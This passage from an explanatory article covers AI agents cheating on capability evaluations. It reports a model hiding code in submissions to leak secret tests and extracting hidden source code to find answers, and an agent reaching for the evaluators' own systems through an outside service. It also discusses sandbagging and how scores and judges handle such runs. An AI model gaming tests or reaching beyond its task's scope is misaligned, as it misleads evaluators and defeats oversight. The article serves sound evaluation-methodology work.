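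The institute didn't lower any published scores as a result. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating hasn't inflated any of them. That assurance depends on the reviewers having caught every case, which they can't prove. The most persistent attempt came in a task that the institute had misconfigured and made impossible to solve, so a broken task can evidently provoke cheating as well as cause failures. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

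### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into a more serious version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR normally summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

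To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. In simplified form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t),

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An invented example shows how cheating affects h. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and passes 18 honestly. It also makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, passing six honestly, passing eight by cheating and failing six.

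| Cheating runs count as | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6/20 = 30% | 7 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 6/12 = 50% | 16 hours |
| Successes | 14/20 = 70% | 91 hours |

The runs are the same in every row. The last estimate is so high because the agent now passes most of the longest tasks, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond their length. This makes the estimate very sensitive to small differences. With one more success on the 16-hour tasks (15 instead of 14), the horizon would be 256 hours.

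METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol have the same pattern:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For a person, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. By comparison, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, whereas for GPT-5.6 Sol it is eight times the bottom under the standard rule and almost 900 times when METR discards the cheating runs.

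METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent program, but its summary doesn't give the rate or the number of cheating runs the search may have missed. In earlier evaluations, METR flagged suspicious runs using LLM judges like those it tested on MALT.

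METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, though it may well have been able to do some of them and found a quicker way. Counting the runs as successes assumes that it could have done all of those tasks honestly, and gives an estimate far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

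Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded on those tasks as often as in its honest runs on similar ones. That assumption is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

If METR found every cheating run, the estimate for an honest GPT-5.6 Sol should lie somewhere between the first figure and the last. That range is too wide to be useful, and any undetected cheating would lower its bottom end. Narrowing it requires new runs in which the shortcuts no longer work. But METR points out that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

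METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Transformer notes that under the standard rule, the model's horizon is roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's. A reader who saw only that figure might think the new model was no improvement, although the test couldn't really show whether it was.

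### Can analysts choose the result they want?

All three horizons come from the same runs, so someone who wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to look weak or strong could have picked one and defended it. Smaller choices can also decide a comparison. Suppose two agents each pass 100 of 200 tasks, and four of each agent's passes are unearned. If an analyst finds the first agent's score suspicious and reads only that agent's transcripts, its score will fall to 48% while the other's stays at 50%. Each correction is valid, but the second agent ranks higher only because the analyst didn't read its transcripts.

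The obvious defence is to set the rules before reading any runs. METR already had a standard rule, so readers can see which of its figures follow from it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends putting the rules in the task. In CAISI's new CVE-Bench prompt, the instructions to the agent state that causing the outcome without using the intended flaw counts as a failure. The old prompt banned looking up extra details about the flaw, but CAISI considered downloading the software's source code acceptable, so a judge that enforced the old wording would have failed legitimate runs. CAISI found that its judges raised fewer false alarms after it rewrote the prompts.

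Rules written in advance can't anticipate every trick, and evaluators disagree about what should count as cheating. The AI Security Institute counts attempts to go outside the task's scope or rules, even if they fail. CAISI counts only shortcuts that solve the task, but includes ones the prompt didn't prohibit. CAISI's *Background* argues for judging by the evaluator's intention, whatever the agent understood, because an unintended solution doesn't measure the intended skill. Counting these solutions as passes also penalises agents that respect the spirit of the task.

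If nobody told an agent not to search the web and it found the answer there, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task itself. That is a good reason not to count the run as a success, but a weaker reason to count it as a failure. A new attempt under a clear rule about web search would show whether the agent can solve the task.

The rule also has to specify how cheating runs are scored. CAISI suggests discarding them when they are rare and having a judge mark them as failures when they are common. If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs but cheated in five of those passes, its score is 45% with the five counted as failures and 45/95 = 47% with them discarded. An analyst who defines "rare" after seeing both figures still has some freedom to choose which one to report.

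Giving every agent the same review prevents the selective correction seen in the 200-task example. The review has to cover failures as well as passes. Terminal-Bench's judge can only lower scores because it reads only passing runs. The audit by Dong and colleagues, described in the first section, examined only recorded failures, so its corrections could only raise scores. If reading every run would take too long, people can read a stratified sample of each agent's runs.

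A judge may not get the same evidence about each agent, even when the procedure is identical. The AI Security Institute didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. In METR's tests, hiding the reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. The reward-hacking result is tentative because METR had only a few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

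Publishing the score from before and after the transcript review shows readers how much the review changed it, and publishing the transcripts lets them repeat the review. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find official fixes in a project's history, they used the leaderboard's public transcripts to assess how much this had affected earlier runs. Outside checks are also useful when the analyst is not fully independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

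These safeguards make it harder to choose a preferred result, but they can't make a failed test reliable. METR had a rule in place and published all the alternatives, and still had no reliable horizon to report. In most evaluations the problem is smaller, and the right treatment depends on what the transcripts show. The table lists the practices above and a few others that follow from the same reasoning.

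| What the transcripts show | What to do with the score |
|---|---|
| The task or environment is broken | Repair it and rerun every agent, or drop the task for all of them |
| The grader rejected a correct result | Count a success and look for the same error in other agents' runs |
| The agent broke a stated rule to pass | Count a failure |
| The agent used a shortcut that no rule prohibited | Close the loophole and rerun; until then, publish the score with these runs as failures and as successes |
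| The agent refused, or its provider blocked the run | Keep the failure in the main score and report the success rate on the remaining runs separately |
| The developer gave the agent the answers | Remove the submission |
| Reviewers can't agree | Keep the original score and report how many such runs there are |

Refusals stay in the main score because a user who gives the agent that task will get a refusal. The separate figure is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do for someone who gets round the refusals, although new attempts with a different prompt would be better evidence. In either case, the report should state how many runs changed, in which direction and for which agent.
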